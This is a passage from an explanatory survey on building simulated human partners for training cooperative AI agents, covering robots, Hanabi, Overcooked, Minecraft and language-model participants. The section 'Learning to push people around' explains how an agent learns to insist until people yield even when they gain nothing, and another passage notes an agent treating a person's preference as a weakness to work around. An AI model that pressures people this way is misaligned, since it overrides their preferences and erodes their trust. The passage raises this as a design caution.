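Suppose someone is walking to a vegan restaurant and will pass a doughnut shop two steps before it. The meal is worth 10, the doughnut is worth 6, and they can have only one. With *k* = 1, the doughnut is worth 6/9, or 0.67, eight steps before the shop, and the meal is worth 10/11, or 0.91, so they plan to walk past. At the shop door, the doughnut is worth 6 and the meal only 3.3, so they go in. If value instead shrank by a constant 5% per step, the meal would be worth 1.5 times as much as the doughnut at every distance, so they would keep to their plan.

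The simulated person overrides the agent when

$$V(s)-Q(s,a)>c,$$

where *V* is the value they expect from their own best action, *Q* is the value they expect from the agent's proposal, and *c* is the cost of overriding. They assume that the agent will agree with them at every later step. This limits their planning, because they consider only the present disagreement and never prepare for the next one.

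In the simulated town, *k* was 7.5. When overriding took almost no effort, the person always stopped for a doughnut. When it took moderate effort, the agent learned to avoid the shop by taking a detour two steps longer than the direct route. The person accepted the detour because saving two steps wasn't worth the effort of overriding. When overriding took a lot of effort, the agent could take the direct route and the person didn't intervene. The agent didn't know *k* or *c* at the start. In the moderate case, it tried the direct route in its first episodes and switched to the detour after the person overrode it.

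Çelikok and colleagues simulated a person who misjudges probabilities while gathering food and repairing a shelter in a small grid. Every move fails 10% of the time, but the simulated person believed that diagonal moves always fail and that other moves fail 55% of the time. The agent worked out these beliefs within about ten steps. It then earned more than the person would have alone, because it could propose diagonal moves where the person would allow them. It also earned more than an agent that ignored the person's beliefs.

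Disagreement is harder to resolve when the person distrusts the evidence. Çelikok and colleagues give the example of a rover that uses a sensor to find good rocks. Suppose the sensor is right 95% of the time but the person thinks it is right only 55% of the time. After one good reading, the agent's belief that a rock is good rises from 50% to 95%, and the person's rises to 55%. The person would need 11 good readings in a row to become 90% sure. That many readings could take longer than driving to the rock, so the agent may do better to follow the person's slower plan.

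Both experiments used simulated people, and the agent's list of possible people included the correct one. In the doughnut experiment, everyone on the list also ranked the restaurants in the same order. A real person who prefers doughnuts might override the agent at the same corner, and the agent would treat their taste as a weakness to work around.

### When a simple model of a person is good enough

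An agent that has only a few dozen interactions with a new person can't estimate a detailed model of that person's mind. *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) studies when an agent using a very simple model of a person gives the same help as one using a complex model. Its example is physiotherapy, in which each session is unpleasant and the benefit comes much later.

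Their simple model, called a chainworld, places the person on a line of steps that leads to recovery. At each step the person either exercises or skips the session, and skipping risks losing progress or giving up altogether. If every session brings certain progress, the value of persisting with *n* sessions left is

$$V(n)=\gamma^{n}G-b\,\frac{1-\gamma^{n}}{1-\gamma},$$

where *G* is the value of recovery, *b* is the burden of a session, and γ is the share of its value that a reward keeps for each session of delay.

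Suppose *G* = 10, *b* = 1, γ = 0.5, and quitting is worth 0. Persisting is worth 1 with two sessions left and −0.5 with three, so the person exercises only when two or fewer sessions are left. The agent can briefly raise γ to 0.8, perhaps by asking the person to imagine being recovered. Persisting is then worth 2.7 with three sessions left and 1.1 with four, but slightly below 0 with five. The agent should therefore intervene when three or four sessions are left, unless the penalty for intervening is too high. With five or more left, the help wouldn't work, and with two or fewer, the person doesn't need it.

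Nofshin and colleagues proved that the best help for any chainworld has this pattern. They also proved the converse, that if the best help for a more complex person has the same pattern, some chainworld leads to exactly the same help. A chainworld can therefore stand in for a person without predicting all of their behaviour correctly. This covers people who become less likely to quit as they near the goal, people who might drop out suddenly after an injury, and people for whom the agent's interventions backfire. The proof shows that a suitable chainworld exists, but not that the agent will find it in time to help. The equivalence also depends on which interventions the agent has and the penalty for using each one.

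Nofshin and colleagues then ran 12 tests of the agent with simulated people who broke the model's assumptions. For five of these tests, the table shows the average reward in the sixth episode with a person, both for the agent and for the best of five other methods. Rewards closer to zero are better.

| How the person differs from the model | Small difference: chainworld | Small difference: best other | Large difference: chainworld | Large difference: best other |
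|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of recovery varies from step to step | −5.5 | −14.8 | −6.9 | −14.7 |
| Patience varies from step to step | −7.8 | −15.8 | −20.7 | −21.2 |
| Choices include Boltzmann errors | −7.2 | −16.0 | −24.3 | −23.4 |
| Model misjudges how close they are to quitting | −10.1 | −15.6 | −27.3 | −24.5 |
| Model misjudges how close they are to the goal | −21.2 | −15.6 | −35.8 | −24.5 |

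When the simulated people differed slightly from the chainworld model, it did better than the other methods in most of the 12 tests. When they differed a lot, it still led in seven. It kept a large lead when the value of recovery or the chance of quitting varied, but was roughly level with the best alternative when patience varied or choices included errors. It fell furthest behind when its measure of distance to the goal was wrong, so a developer with little data should first make sure that this measure is right. These results exclude simulated people who could not have reached the goal even with the best possible help, and Nofshin and colleagues had not yet tested the model with real patients.

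They also left out people who plan only a few steps ahead, who can look impatient but need different help. With three sessions left, the impatient person in the example skips the next session when recovery is worth 10, but would exercise if it were worth 15. Someone who plans only two sessions ahead would see two unpleasant sessions and no recovery, so no final reward, however large, would persuade them, though a milestone after the next session might. A developer can't tell from records of skipped sessions alone which of these limits to give the simulated person, but could find out by varying the final reward in an experiment.

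## Building a partner that learns and forms conventions with the agent

As people get to know a partner, they shorten their descriptions, settle who does what, and drop plans that keep clashing with the other person's. A simulated pilot that has slow reactions but doesn't learn flies its hundredth landing the same way as its first. An agent that trains only with unchanging partners like this gets no practice at forming a convention with someone.

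Psychologists study such changes with repeated reference games, in which a speaker describes the same abstract figures to the same listener over several rounds. A speaker might begin with "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and, three to six repetitions later, say only "martini". *From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) discusses a 1992 experiment that replaced the listener after six rounds. Speakers went back to long descriptions, then shortened them again with the new listener. A simulated speaker whose messages just got shorter every round would not reproduce the return to long descriptions.

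### Beliefs about one partner and about people in general

In the Rational Speech Acts model, speaker and listener share one fixed set of word meanings. Hawkins and colleagues make the meanings uncertain and give each player two layers of belief. One layer, φ*ₖ*, is what words mean to partner *k*. The other, Θ, is what words tend to mean to people in general. After each round the player adds what happened to its record *Dₖ* of that partner and updates both layers by Bayes' rule:

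$$P(\phi_k,\Theta\mid D_k)\propto P(D_k\mid\phi_k)\,P(\phi_k\mid\Theta)\,P(\Theta).$$

Suppose a speaker has to pick out one of two abstract figures, and the target is the same for three rounds. The speaker can say "martini", "lamp" or both. For each word, the speaker thinks there is a 20% chance that 95% of listeners would take it to mean the target, and an 80% chance that only 45% would. The speaker therefore thinks a new listener has a 55% chance of understanding each word, the starting value that Hawkins and colleagues used in a similar simulation.

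The listener follows their own understanding of the words 90% of the time. If the two words point to different figures, the listener guesses. Saying both words is safer, because a listener who misunderstands one of them will guess instead of confidently choosing the wrong figure. As in the Rational Speech Acts model, the speaker weighs clarity against effort. It averages clarity over the possible meanings and subtracts 0.2 for each extra word.

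Before the first round, the speaker gives a probability of 0.30 to both words meaning the target, 0.50 to the words conflicting, and 0.20 to both meaning the other figure. The speaker says both words and the listener picks correctly, which happens with probability 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1 in those three cases. Bayes' rule changes the probabilities to 0.50, 0.46 and 0.04. In half of the conflicting cases "martini" is the word that means the target, so belief in "martini" rises to 0.50 + 0.23, or 0.73. Had the listener picked the wrong figure, it would have fallen to 0.33. If every pick is correct, the game continues like this:

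| Round | Belief that "martini" means the target to this listener | Clarity gained by saying both words | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.25 | "martini lamp" |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.23 | "martini lamp" |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.17 | "martini" |
| First round with a new listener | 0.62 | 0.21 | "martini lamp" |

By round 3 the second word is no longer worth adding, and after that round the speaker's belief about this listener reaches 0.98. But one listener is weak evidence about everyone else, so the chance that "martini" is widely understood has risen only from 20% to 34%, and the speaker uses both words again with a stranger. If three listeners in a row clearly understood the word as intended, the belief about a fourth would start at 0.80, and the short label would be worth using immediately.

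Hawkins and colleagues simulated 1,000 pairs in a version with four words, and the average message shrank from about 1.5 words to about 1. Their players also forget, because the model gives older evidence less weight. At their setting of 0.8 per round, a result from five rounds ago counts about a third as much as the latest one.

A developer building this partner should also simulate what happens after a misunderstanding. The speaker learns what the listener took the word to mean, and the listener learns what the speaker intended. Each may then adopt the other's meaning, so they can misunderstand each other again in the next round.

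### A person who may or may not follow the robot

Physical tasks have conventions too. *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) studied a person and a robot carrying a table out of a room. They can turn the table so that the robot faces the door, which gives its sensors a clear view, or faces away. If they push in opposite directions, the table doesn't move.

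Their bounded-memory adaptation model assumes that the person uses the last *k* steps to identify the plan that they and the robot have each mostly been following. If the plans differ, the person switches to the robot's plan with probability α, called adaptability, and otherwise keeps to their own. A person with α = 0 never switches, and one with α = 1 switches immediately. Unlike the speaker in the reference game, this person doesn't become more confident with experience.

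The robot has to estimate α. In the experiments it considered five values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and initially treated them as equally likely. One refusal to switch multiplies the probability of each value by 1 − α, which lowers the average estimate from 0.5 to 0.25. A second refusal lowers it to 0.17. The robot plans for the highest total reward given these beliefs, so it starts by pushing towards the better arrangement and gives in once the person seems unlikely to follow.

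A short memory can lead the robot to misinterpret what a person does. In a pilot study with 30 people, Nikolaidis and colleagues set the memory length *k* to 1. In 23% of cases the person and robot kept swapping plans, like two pedestrians who sidestep the same way. When people returned to their original plan, the robot wrongly treated this as following its lead. The main experiments used *k* = 3.

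For the main trial, the researchers kept data from 69 online participants who had initially preferred the worse arrangement. Participants chose directions by clicking buttons and watched videos of the result. Of those who worked with the robot that estimated α, 57% switched to the better arrangement, compared with 26% of those whose robot had learned their preference by swapping roles with them. A third robot always moved toward the better arrangement, so everyone who worked with it had to switch, and participants rated it less trustworthy than the robot that estimated α.

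*Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) gave the simulated person a separate probability of obeying a spoken command. In the paper's online trial, everyone switched to the robot's way of turning the table when the robot could ask them to, compared with 60% when it could only push. Having the robot say that it thought it knew the best way had no similar effect, because participants doubted that it did.

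In the model, a person either copies the robot's plan or keeps their own. Nikolaidis's thesis, *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), also covers people who respond to a robot without copying it, by modelling the interaction as a repeated game.

### When the agent refuses to yield

The two models predict different responses to an agent that won't give way. In the bounded-memory model, someone with α = 0.25 has a 58% chance of switching within three steps of conflict and a 94% chance within ten. Anyone with an α above 0 eventually switches, and agreement more than *k* steps ago makes no difference.

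In the hierarchical model, how strongly the simulated speaker resists a change in a word's meaning depends on its past success with that word. Suppose the agent is the listener and now picks the other figure whenever it hears "martini". If the speaker has never used the word with this agent, one wrong pick lowers its belief in its original meaning from 0.55 to 0.12, and it starts using the word the agent's way. After the three successful rounds above, one wrong pick lowers that belief only from 0.98 to 0.83, and a second wrong pick lowers it to 0.35. Nothing in the model makes the speaker keep its own meaning, so it will accept any meaning that the agent applies consistently.

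People who held out against the robot once tended to hold out again, which neither model predicts. Nikolaidis and colleagues had 43 people carry the table in two sessions, and reset the robot's estimate of α in between. Among those who held out in the first session, trust in the robot had grown, but only 13% switched in the second. In another experiment, 58 people carried the table and then had to pass the robot in a hallway. Of those who had held out with the table, 79% held out again in the hallway. Several explained that they expected the robot to give way because it had done so before.

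A realistic partner therefore also needs a belief about how readily the agent yields, so that each time the partner wins, it holds out longer the next time. Nikolaidis and colleagues proposed this relationship but did not test it. In their data, people who began with more trust in the robot and less confidence in themselves were more likely to adapt, so initial trust and self-confidence may also influence whether a partner yields.

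### Training over a whole relationship

Training with a partner that learns seems to conflict with the earlier advice to freeze the partner. The program can freeze how the partner learns while letting its beliefs change during play:

1. It draws a person, which means a set of initial beliefs, a rate of forgetting and, for physical tasks, an adaptability. These stay fixed.
2. The agent and partner play a whole sequence of rounds. The partner updates its beliefs after each one, and the agent's policy takes the full history as input.
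3. The learning algorithm adjusts the agent according to the total reward over the sequence.
4. The program erases both players' memories of each other and draws a new person.

Suppose an agent has to identify the same figure for its partner six times. A full description takes 6 words and always works. Adding a one-word label brings it to 7 words, and the partner then understands the label alone. Teaching the label therefore takes 12 words over the six rounds, while repeating the description takes 36. If the algorithm rewards each round separately, the agent never teaches the label, because doing so takes an extra word in the first round. The agent also never teaches it if the program clears the partner's memory after every round. If the program fails to clear that memory between partners, the agent learns to use labels that new partners have never heard.

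The reset should happen only when the person changes. In the table experiments, the robot's estimate returned to its starting value but the participants remembered everything, so the robot repeated an attempt that had already failed with most of the holdouts. A simulated person who has worked with other agents should also keep what they learned about agents in general, as the speaker keeps Θ when φ*ₖ* starts over.

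### Learning to push people around

An agent rewarded over a whole sequence of interactions can earn more reward by changing how its partner behaves. If simulated people give way more readily than real ones, the agent learns to insist.

Suppose the agent's preferred arrangement is worth 10 to the agent, the person's is worth 7, and each step of deadlock subtracts 1. An agent that insists until the person switches waits 1/α steps on average, so it earns 10 − 1/α. This is more than the 7 it would get by yielding whenever α is above one third. If every simulated person has an α of 0.75, the agent earns 8.7 by insisting and has no reason to learn to yield.

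In a hallway trial with 65 people, 48% gave way to the robot. Nikolaidis and colleagues estimated an average α of 0.85 for those who gave way and 0.07 for the rest. If half of people had an α of 0.85 and the other half 0.07, the stubborn agent would average 2.3, while an agent that yielded at once would earn 7. An agent that pushed for one step and then yielded would earn 7.4, but it can learn to do this only if its training includes people who hold out.

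Including them corrects the agent's estimate of how people respond, but not its goal. In the hallway experiment, the researchers told the robot that the better side was whichever one the participant preferred, only to create a conflict. Nearly half the participants moved over, although they gained nothing by it. This would register as a success in an agent's score. To discourage an agent from behaving this way, a developer has to include the person's preferences in the reward, along with a penalty for losing their trust.

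### Conventions in Hanabi with different partners

A simulated person should rely on conventions about as much as people do, and how much people do depends on their partner. Fukushima and colleagues found that the cards people play in Hanabi fail less often than the literal content of hints predicts, and they call the difference the convention gap. They analysed games between people, as well as 15,472 cards that people played in games with one of three rule-based agents. Two of the agents, Full and Intentional, choose hints to prompt a particular action from the person, while the third, Outer, doesn't.

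| Partner | Expected failures | Actual failures | Convention gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 |
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | 24.1 |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | 20.2 |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | 6.2 |

The program assigned the agent at random for each game, and people took similar literal risks with all three agents. All 22 people who had played at least three games with both Full and Outer had a larger gap with Full than with Outer.

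The contrast is sharper for cards that no hint had pointed to. In games between people, these cards failed 22% of the time, compared with 69% predicted from the literal content of the hints. In games with the agents, they failed 84% of the time, worse than the predicted 72%. A simulated person who reads meaning into the absence of a hint would fit the people who played with each other but badly misrepresent those who played with the agents. The people who played with each other probably also knew more conventions to begin with.

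Developers can use these figures to test a simulated person by pairing it with Full, Intentional and Outer and checking whether its gap shrinks with Outer, as people's did. Matching the overall average for play with agents is not enough, because a partner with a fixed gap of 16 points would do that without reproducing the smaller gap with Outer. A large gap does not prove that a partner is humanlike either, because programs trained to interpret one another's hints at increasing depth reached a gap of 21.7 points.

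The results don't show how quickly conventions form. Half the participants played two games or fewer with the agents, so their existing habits, such as taking a hint as a request to play the card, probably caused much of the gap with Full. Fukushima and colleagues note that their measure can't distinguish such habits from adaptation to a particular partner.

### Why the agent needs assumptions about how people adapt

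Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, proved that no algorithm can guarantee that an agent will learn to cooperate with every partner, even if the partners forgive every mistake. With such a guarantee, designers could take the simpler approach of building the agent without a model of human learning.

Their setting is a game with a finite table of payoffs between 0 and 1, which the agent knows, repeated forever. Only the long-run average counts. The partner is forgiving in an exact sense: whenever the agent commits for good to one of a given set of strategies, its average payoff approaches a value that doesn't depend on what happened earlier. Regret is the average the agent would have earned by following the best of those strategies from the start, minus what it actually earns. For any learning algorithm and any *N*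 of at least 3, there is a game with *N* actions per player and a forgiving partner for which

$$\text{regret}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{N-2}{N}-\delta\right)^{2},$$

where δ can be as small as one likes. With ten actions, the agent can lose about 0.32 of a possible 1 per round.

The proof uses a game in which both players score only if they choose the same action. If the agent eventually settles on one action, the partner plays at random until that has probably happened, then matches only an action that the agent was unlikely to settle on. If the agent never stops exploring, the partner predicts how long the agent will stay with each action and starts matching only after that time. The agent nearly always switches before then, so it doesn't learn that it would have scored by staying.

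Such a partner has to know the agent's algorithm. If that algorithm may either settle or keep exploring, the partner may also need to do something no computer can do. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a computable learner could succeed with every computable forgiving partner. Their theorem shows that assuming a partner is adaptive and forgiving isn't enough to guarantee that an agent can learn to cooperate with it. Agents may still be able to learn to cooperate with people, who don't plan their behaviour around an agent's code.

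A more ordinary partner can cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose a person responds to whichever action the agent has chosen most often. After 100 rounds of one action, the agent must choose a different one 101 times before the person follows, and an agent that tries it for only 20 rounds will wrongly conclude that it doesn't work. If the weight of each remembered action is instead multiplied by 0.8 every round, four rounds are enough, however long the history. The agent can therefore use a cognitive model with limited memory to work out how long a fair trial needs to be. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest limiting how many steps people reason about each other, as in the cognitive hierarchy.

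Recordings of people working together can also supply the missing information. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations of Socially Rational Agents* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) considers repeated games of finite length in which players don't know each other's payoffs. It assumes that everyone in a population learns with little regret and that any two members cooperate efficiently. Without recordings, an agent still can't be sure of cooperating with the population's members, because their conventions may be arbitrary.

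With recordings, the agent can imitate a member of the population just long enough to reach an efficient arrangement and then hold to it. A partner who learns well will either stay with the arrangement or move to a better one. Imitating people this briefly takes far fewer recordings than imitating them for the whole game, where the number needed grows exponentially with the game's length. However, the guarantee covers only payoffs in the game, not how people feel about a partner that refuses to adapt. The table-carrying robot that never gave in got everyone to switch but lost some of their trust.

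## Choosing between a cognitive model and a model fitted to human data

The same recordings can be used to teach an agent how people coordinate and to fit a model that acts as its simulated partner. Such a model can reproduce habits that no theory mentions, but the recordings provide little evidence about how people act in situations that never came up.

Suppose 100 pairs of people have played a cooking game in a kitchen with one pot. A model fitted to their games should predict well what the next person will do in that kitchen. It is less reliable if the kitchen gets a second pot, or if the person's partner is an agent that moves plates before anyone needs them. A cognitive model can still make a sensible prediction in both cases if its assumptions about people are roughly right, because it can plan a route to the new pot or to the moved plates.

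The choice depends on how much human data the developer has, how far the agent's task will differ from the recorded one, and how much the simulated partner must respond to behaviour that nobody in the recordings encountered.

### Copying recorded actions

Behaviour cloning treats the recordings as *N* pairs, each made up of a situation *s* and the action *b* that the person took. Training adjusts the clone's policy μ to minimise

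$$L(\mu)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\mu(b_i\mid s_i).$$

This quantity is called the cross-entropy, and lower is better. A clone scores 0.69 if it gives every recorded action a probability of 0.5, and 2.30 if it gives each one a probability of 0.1. The formula contains no reward, so the clone learns people's pauses and detours along with their good moves.

A clone's errors compound once it starts to play. Its own earlier moves help determine the situations it faces, so one odd move can put it in a situation that the recordings of people don't cover, where its next move is likely to be odd too. Suppose it has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step and never recovers from one. On average, it will be off course for about 2 of the first 20 steps, but for about 37 of the first 100. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* that, in the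 worst case, the total error grows with the square of the number of steps.

Carroll and colleagues had only about 16 games between people for each of their five Overcooked kitchens, so they gave the clone 64 hand-picked numbers describing each situation, such as the position of the nearest onion relative to the player. The clones still got stuck, sometimes repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers added a rule that made a clone act at random after three steps in the same place.

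Even this crude partner was useful for training. In a trial, 60 people recruited online each played in all five kitchens with one of three agents, which had trained in self-play, with a small population of other learning agents, or with the clone. The agent trained with the clone scored highest in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of the other two agents in the remaining two. One advantage was its flexibility. In a kitchen with two pots, it used both, whereas the self-play agent used only the top one and stood waiting for soup from it while the person filled the bottom one.

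The statistical evidence for this advantage is moderate. The advantage over self-play was significant (*p* = 0.01) when Carroll and colleagues left out games in which people did nothing or seemed to be provoking the agent instead of cooking, but not quite significant (*p* = 0.06) when those games were included. The advantage was also smaller with people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to work around the self-play agent's fixed habits, which the human proxy could not do. Strouse and colleagues later did better with varied self-play partners, so a clone is not always worth the effort of collecting recordings.

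### Starting from competent play

A neural network normally starts with random settings, so an untrained clone in effect predicts that people act at random. It then needs much of the human data to learn the basics of the task. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, instead started the clone with the settings of an agent that had learned through self-play to perform well across many kitchens. The clone then had to learn from the human data only how people differ from a good player.

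Both kinds of clone were trained on 20 games, each played in a different kitchen, and tested in five new kitchens. The ordinary clone delivered no soups. The clone with the head start scored much closer to the person it was meant to copy, even though the two clones had almost the same cross-entropy.

The ordinary clone was useless at cooking because more than half of the recorded actions were "wait", and it gave waiting too high a probability. This kept its cross-entropy low and made it a fair predictor of single actions, so a developer who checks only the cross-entropy would miss the problem.

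The agent trained with the ordinary clone did worse than a plain self-play agent, while agents trained with the improved clones scored best in most of the kitchens, sometimes by a small margin. However, the "person" in this study was a program, with some settings fitted to human data and others chosen by hand. Yang and colleagues did not test the method with real people.

### Adding a planner to the clone

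Another remedy for an incompetent clone is to let it look ahead. A method from 2022 called piKL runs a tree search, like the simulated human in Watch-And-Help, but uses the clone's probabilities to decide which actions to explore. The result is approximately the policy that solves

$$\max_{\mu}\ \sum_b \mu(b\mid s)\,Q(s,b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\mu_{\text{clone}}\,\|\,\mu\right).$$

The first term rewards valuable actions, and the second penalizes departing from the clone, with weight λ. Suppose a clone building a wall pauses with probability 0.7 and places the right block with probability 0.3, and placing the block is worth 1 more than pausing. The piKL partner places the block 55% of the time with λ = 1 and 38% of the time with λ = 3. With a very large λ, it behaves like the clone.

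*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) compared piKL with clones and pure reward maximisers in a version of the building game Minecraft. A person sees the blueprint of a house, and an agent has to help build it without seeing the blueprint. Both can place and break blocks in an 11 by 10 by 10 grid. The pair gains 1 point for each correct change and loses 1 point for each incorrect one. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, so the agent can't score every goal as the household agents did.

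This task was too hard for a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Early in training, most of the blocks the agent placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even with an adjusted reward, it built only 7% of the house when paired with a cloned partner. The researchers' own method, AssistanceZero, trains a network to predict the finished house and the person's next action, then uses those predictions to plan. Its agent built 27% of the house and reduced the number of times the partner placed or broke a block from 200 to 158.

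The human data came from five people who built 18 houses between them. They built half of the houses alone and half with an experienced player, who could watch them but couldn't see the blueprint. Laidlaw and colleagues made eight simulated people:

- Two learned to build from reward alone. One used standard reinforcement learning with a bonus for varied actions, which approximates Boltzmann rationality. The other used AlphaZero, the combination of learning and tree search known from chess and Go.
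- Three were clones, trained on the solo games, the assisted games or both.
- Three used piKL, each with one of those clones.

The table compares the reward-based models, the clone and piKL model that used all the recordings, and the real people. The percentages show how much of a house each completed when building alone.

| Builder | Cross-entropy, solo games | Cross-entropy, assisted games | Built after 5 min | After 10 min | After 20 min |
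|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-like model | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Clone | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| People | – | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

Both reward-based models had nearly finished the house when people were less than halfway through. They also predicted people's actions badly. The Boltzmann-like model did worse than guessing evenly among the more than 20,000 possible actions, which would score about 10. It assigned high probability to the actions that would finish the house fastest, but people chose other actions.

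In the solo games, the clone assigned a typical probability of 15% to the action a person took, but it built far too slowly, probably because its errors compounded. piKL predicted people's actions almost as well, at 14%, and nearly matched the human pace.

That match is partly by design, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the weight given to the clone after comparing the results with the human pace. The partner built 60% of the house in five minutes with a lower weight and 36% with a higher one. Still, a single weight brought the partner close to the human pace at every time they checked. The reward-based models weren't adjusted this way and lacked the human limits described earlier, such as slow reactions. Their failure is evidence against assuming that people are fast, near-optimal builders, but it doesn't rule out every cognitive model.

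To find the best training partner, the researchers trained an agent with each of the eight simulated people and tested each agent with all eight, for 100 houses per pair. Agents trained with piKL partners did best overall. With them, the pair completed more of the house and the simulated person had to do less. Agents trained with the two reward-based models did worst. Since three of the eight test partners also used piKL, the comparison may somewhat favour the agents trained with it.

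Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the AssistanceZero agent trained with the piKL model in the table with 16 real users. After a practice round, each person built the same house four more times: alone, with this agent, with an agent trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. The order varied between participants. People needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero agent than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating agent and 4.0 for the human expert. Several were impressed that it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built a wall too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it could remove the others.

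This trial shows that an agent trained with a piKL partner can help real people. No agent trained with a plain clone or a reward-based model took part, so the trial doesn't show whether piKL was necessary. The evidence for piKL over those alternatives comes from the simulated comparison.

### When the data lack the reaction that matters

Half of the Minecraft houses involved a helper, so the recordings contained at least some of the ways people respond to one. Swamy and colleagues studied a case in which the most important reaction was missing from the data. Their agent drives a car in the middle lane of a three-lane road, and trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes. Another driver is approaching from behind in the left lane. The agent does best by moving in front of this driver, who will slow down to make room. If it doesn't expect the driver to slow down, it waits for them to pass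 and loses time.

The agent planned its moves with one of two models of the driver. The cognitive model assumed that the driver maximises a weighted sum of goals, such as making progress, staying in lane and avoiding collisions, and learned the weights from recorded driving. It also assumed, unrealistically, that the driver knows the agent's plan. The fitted model was a neural network that predicted the driver's moves from the agent's plan and both cars' recent movements. Both models started with data from a driver alone on the road, so the data contained no reactions to other cars.

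The agent with the cognitive model merged successfully almost from the start. Because the model assumed that the driver wanted to avoid collisions, it predicted that the driver would slow down, even though the data contained no example of this. The network predicted no such reaction, so its agent waited. Adding recordings in which another car drove nearby at constant speed didn't help.

Collecting new data while the agent drove didn't help either, because the agent never cut in and so the recordings never showed a driver making room. The network matched the cognitive model only when Swamy and colleagues added examples in which an ideal agent did cut in, and it then needed about ten times as much data as the cognitive model.

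These drivers behaved exactly as the cognitive model assumed. The researchers then changed them in eight ways that broke its assumptions. For example, some drivers couldn't see cars in their blind spots, others planned only one step ahead, and an aggressive one tried to stay in front of the agent. The cognitive model still led to better plans than the network when data were scarce. With more data, the network did as well in most cases, but it never did better.

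The cognitive model's predictions were not always better than the network's. It wrongly predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down, which led the agent to merge. Merging worked out better over the whole drive, but the agent planned only a few steps ahead and would not have merged if the prediction had been right. The wrong prediction happened to make up for the short planning horizon. Swamy and colleagues expect that a fitted model with enough suitable data will generally do better than a cognitive model.

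All the drivers were simulated, and most of the changed versions still maximised a reward much like the one the cognitive model assumed. This probably explains much of the apparent conflict with the Minecraft study, where the reward-based models were worst at predicting real people. Swamy and colleagues provide good evidence that a roughly correct theory can fill gaps in the data, but not that their theory is roughly correct for human drivers.

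### Language models as simulated people

Large language models are trained on human writing, so a language model is in a sense a ready-made fitted model. Language models already play PACT's household partners and the simulated users in many agent benchmarks. A language model that answers fluently may still not make the choices people make, and two studies from 2026 directly test whether it does.

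Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, used the older model GPT-4o to predict how people play strategic games. They began with a game in which two players each request an amount from 11 to 20 and receive it, plus a bonus for requesting exactly one less than the other player. A player who expects the other to request 20 should therefore request 19, one who expects 19 should request 18, and so on. They wrote prompts describing different depths of this reasoning and found the mixture of prompts that best matched a set of fewer than 200 human choices.

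Next, 4,500 people each played one of 1,500 games drawn at random from a set of 883,320 new ones. In the average game, the prompted model gave people's actual choices about 1.5 times as much probability as the cognitive hierarchy model did (for example, 30% instead of 20%). The prompted model also beat GPT-4o without special instructions by a factor of 1.54 and the game-theoretic equilibrium by a factor of 1.38.

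The prompts came from level-k theory, so this result supports combining a cognitive model with a fitted one over using either alone. Prompts not based on a relevant theory, such as personality types or historical figures, could match people in one version of the first game but not in others.

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, with less encouraging results. They repeated 12 published human experiments with ten language models in place of the participants. They scored 45 hypotheses that later human studies had supported, such as the finding that people prefer a sure option when a choice is described in terms of gains. Each model was tested with four kinds of prompt, from no description to a detailed backstory.

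One score estimates how often the simulated and human experiments lead to the same conclusion about whether an effect exists and in which direction. It ranged from 0.36 to 0.59, although uncertainty in the human results keeps even a perfect simulation somewhat below 1. A second score compares the sizes of the effects, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than between unrelated numbers. No combination of model and prompt scored above 0.29 on it. The language models often missed an effect or got its direction wrong, and they were even less accurate about its size.

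Adding detail to the prompt did not reliably help. With a backstory, Gemini 3 Flash's agreement score rose from 0.50 to 0.67 for experiments on individual judgement but fell from 0.51 to 0.20 for strategic games. A developer who chose that prompt because it made individual judgements more realistic would get a worse partner for a task that depends on anticipating others. Many of the models Liu and colleagues tested were small or inexpensive, so the strongest current models may do better.

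Both studies mainly use questionnaires and short games, not long tasks in which a person works alongside an agent. A language model that predicts a person's first move well could still drift away from human behaviour over 100 steps, as behaviour-cloned models do.

### A procedure for choosing

A developer can settle most cases in this order:

1. **Check what the recordings cover.** List the situations the agent will face and the new things it might learn to do, such as cutting in front of a driver. If the recordings show how people respond to these, start with a clone, and keep some people's games aside for testing. If the people differ widely, a generative method such as GAMMA can learn to produce a range of partners.
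2. **Let the clone do the task by itself.** If it gets stuck or works much more slowly than people, start its training from a self-play agent's settings or add planning with piKL. Set the weight on the clone with some people's games and check the pace against others.
3. **Use a cognitive model where important reactions are missing.** Make sure it contains the motive that produces the reaction, as the wish to avoid collisions did for the drivers. Add human limits on speed and perception, and use the available recordings to fit a few parameters.
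4. **Consider a language model if the partner must talk or have goals too varied to list.** Base the prompts on a theory of the behaviour that matters. Choose them with data from one task and test them on a different task that should involve the same behaviour.
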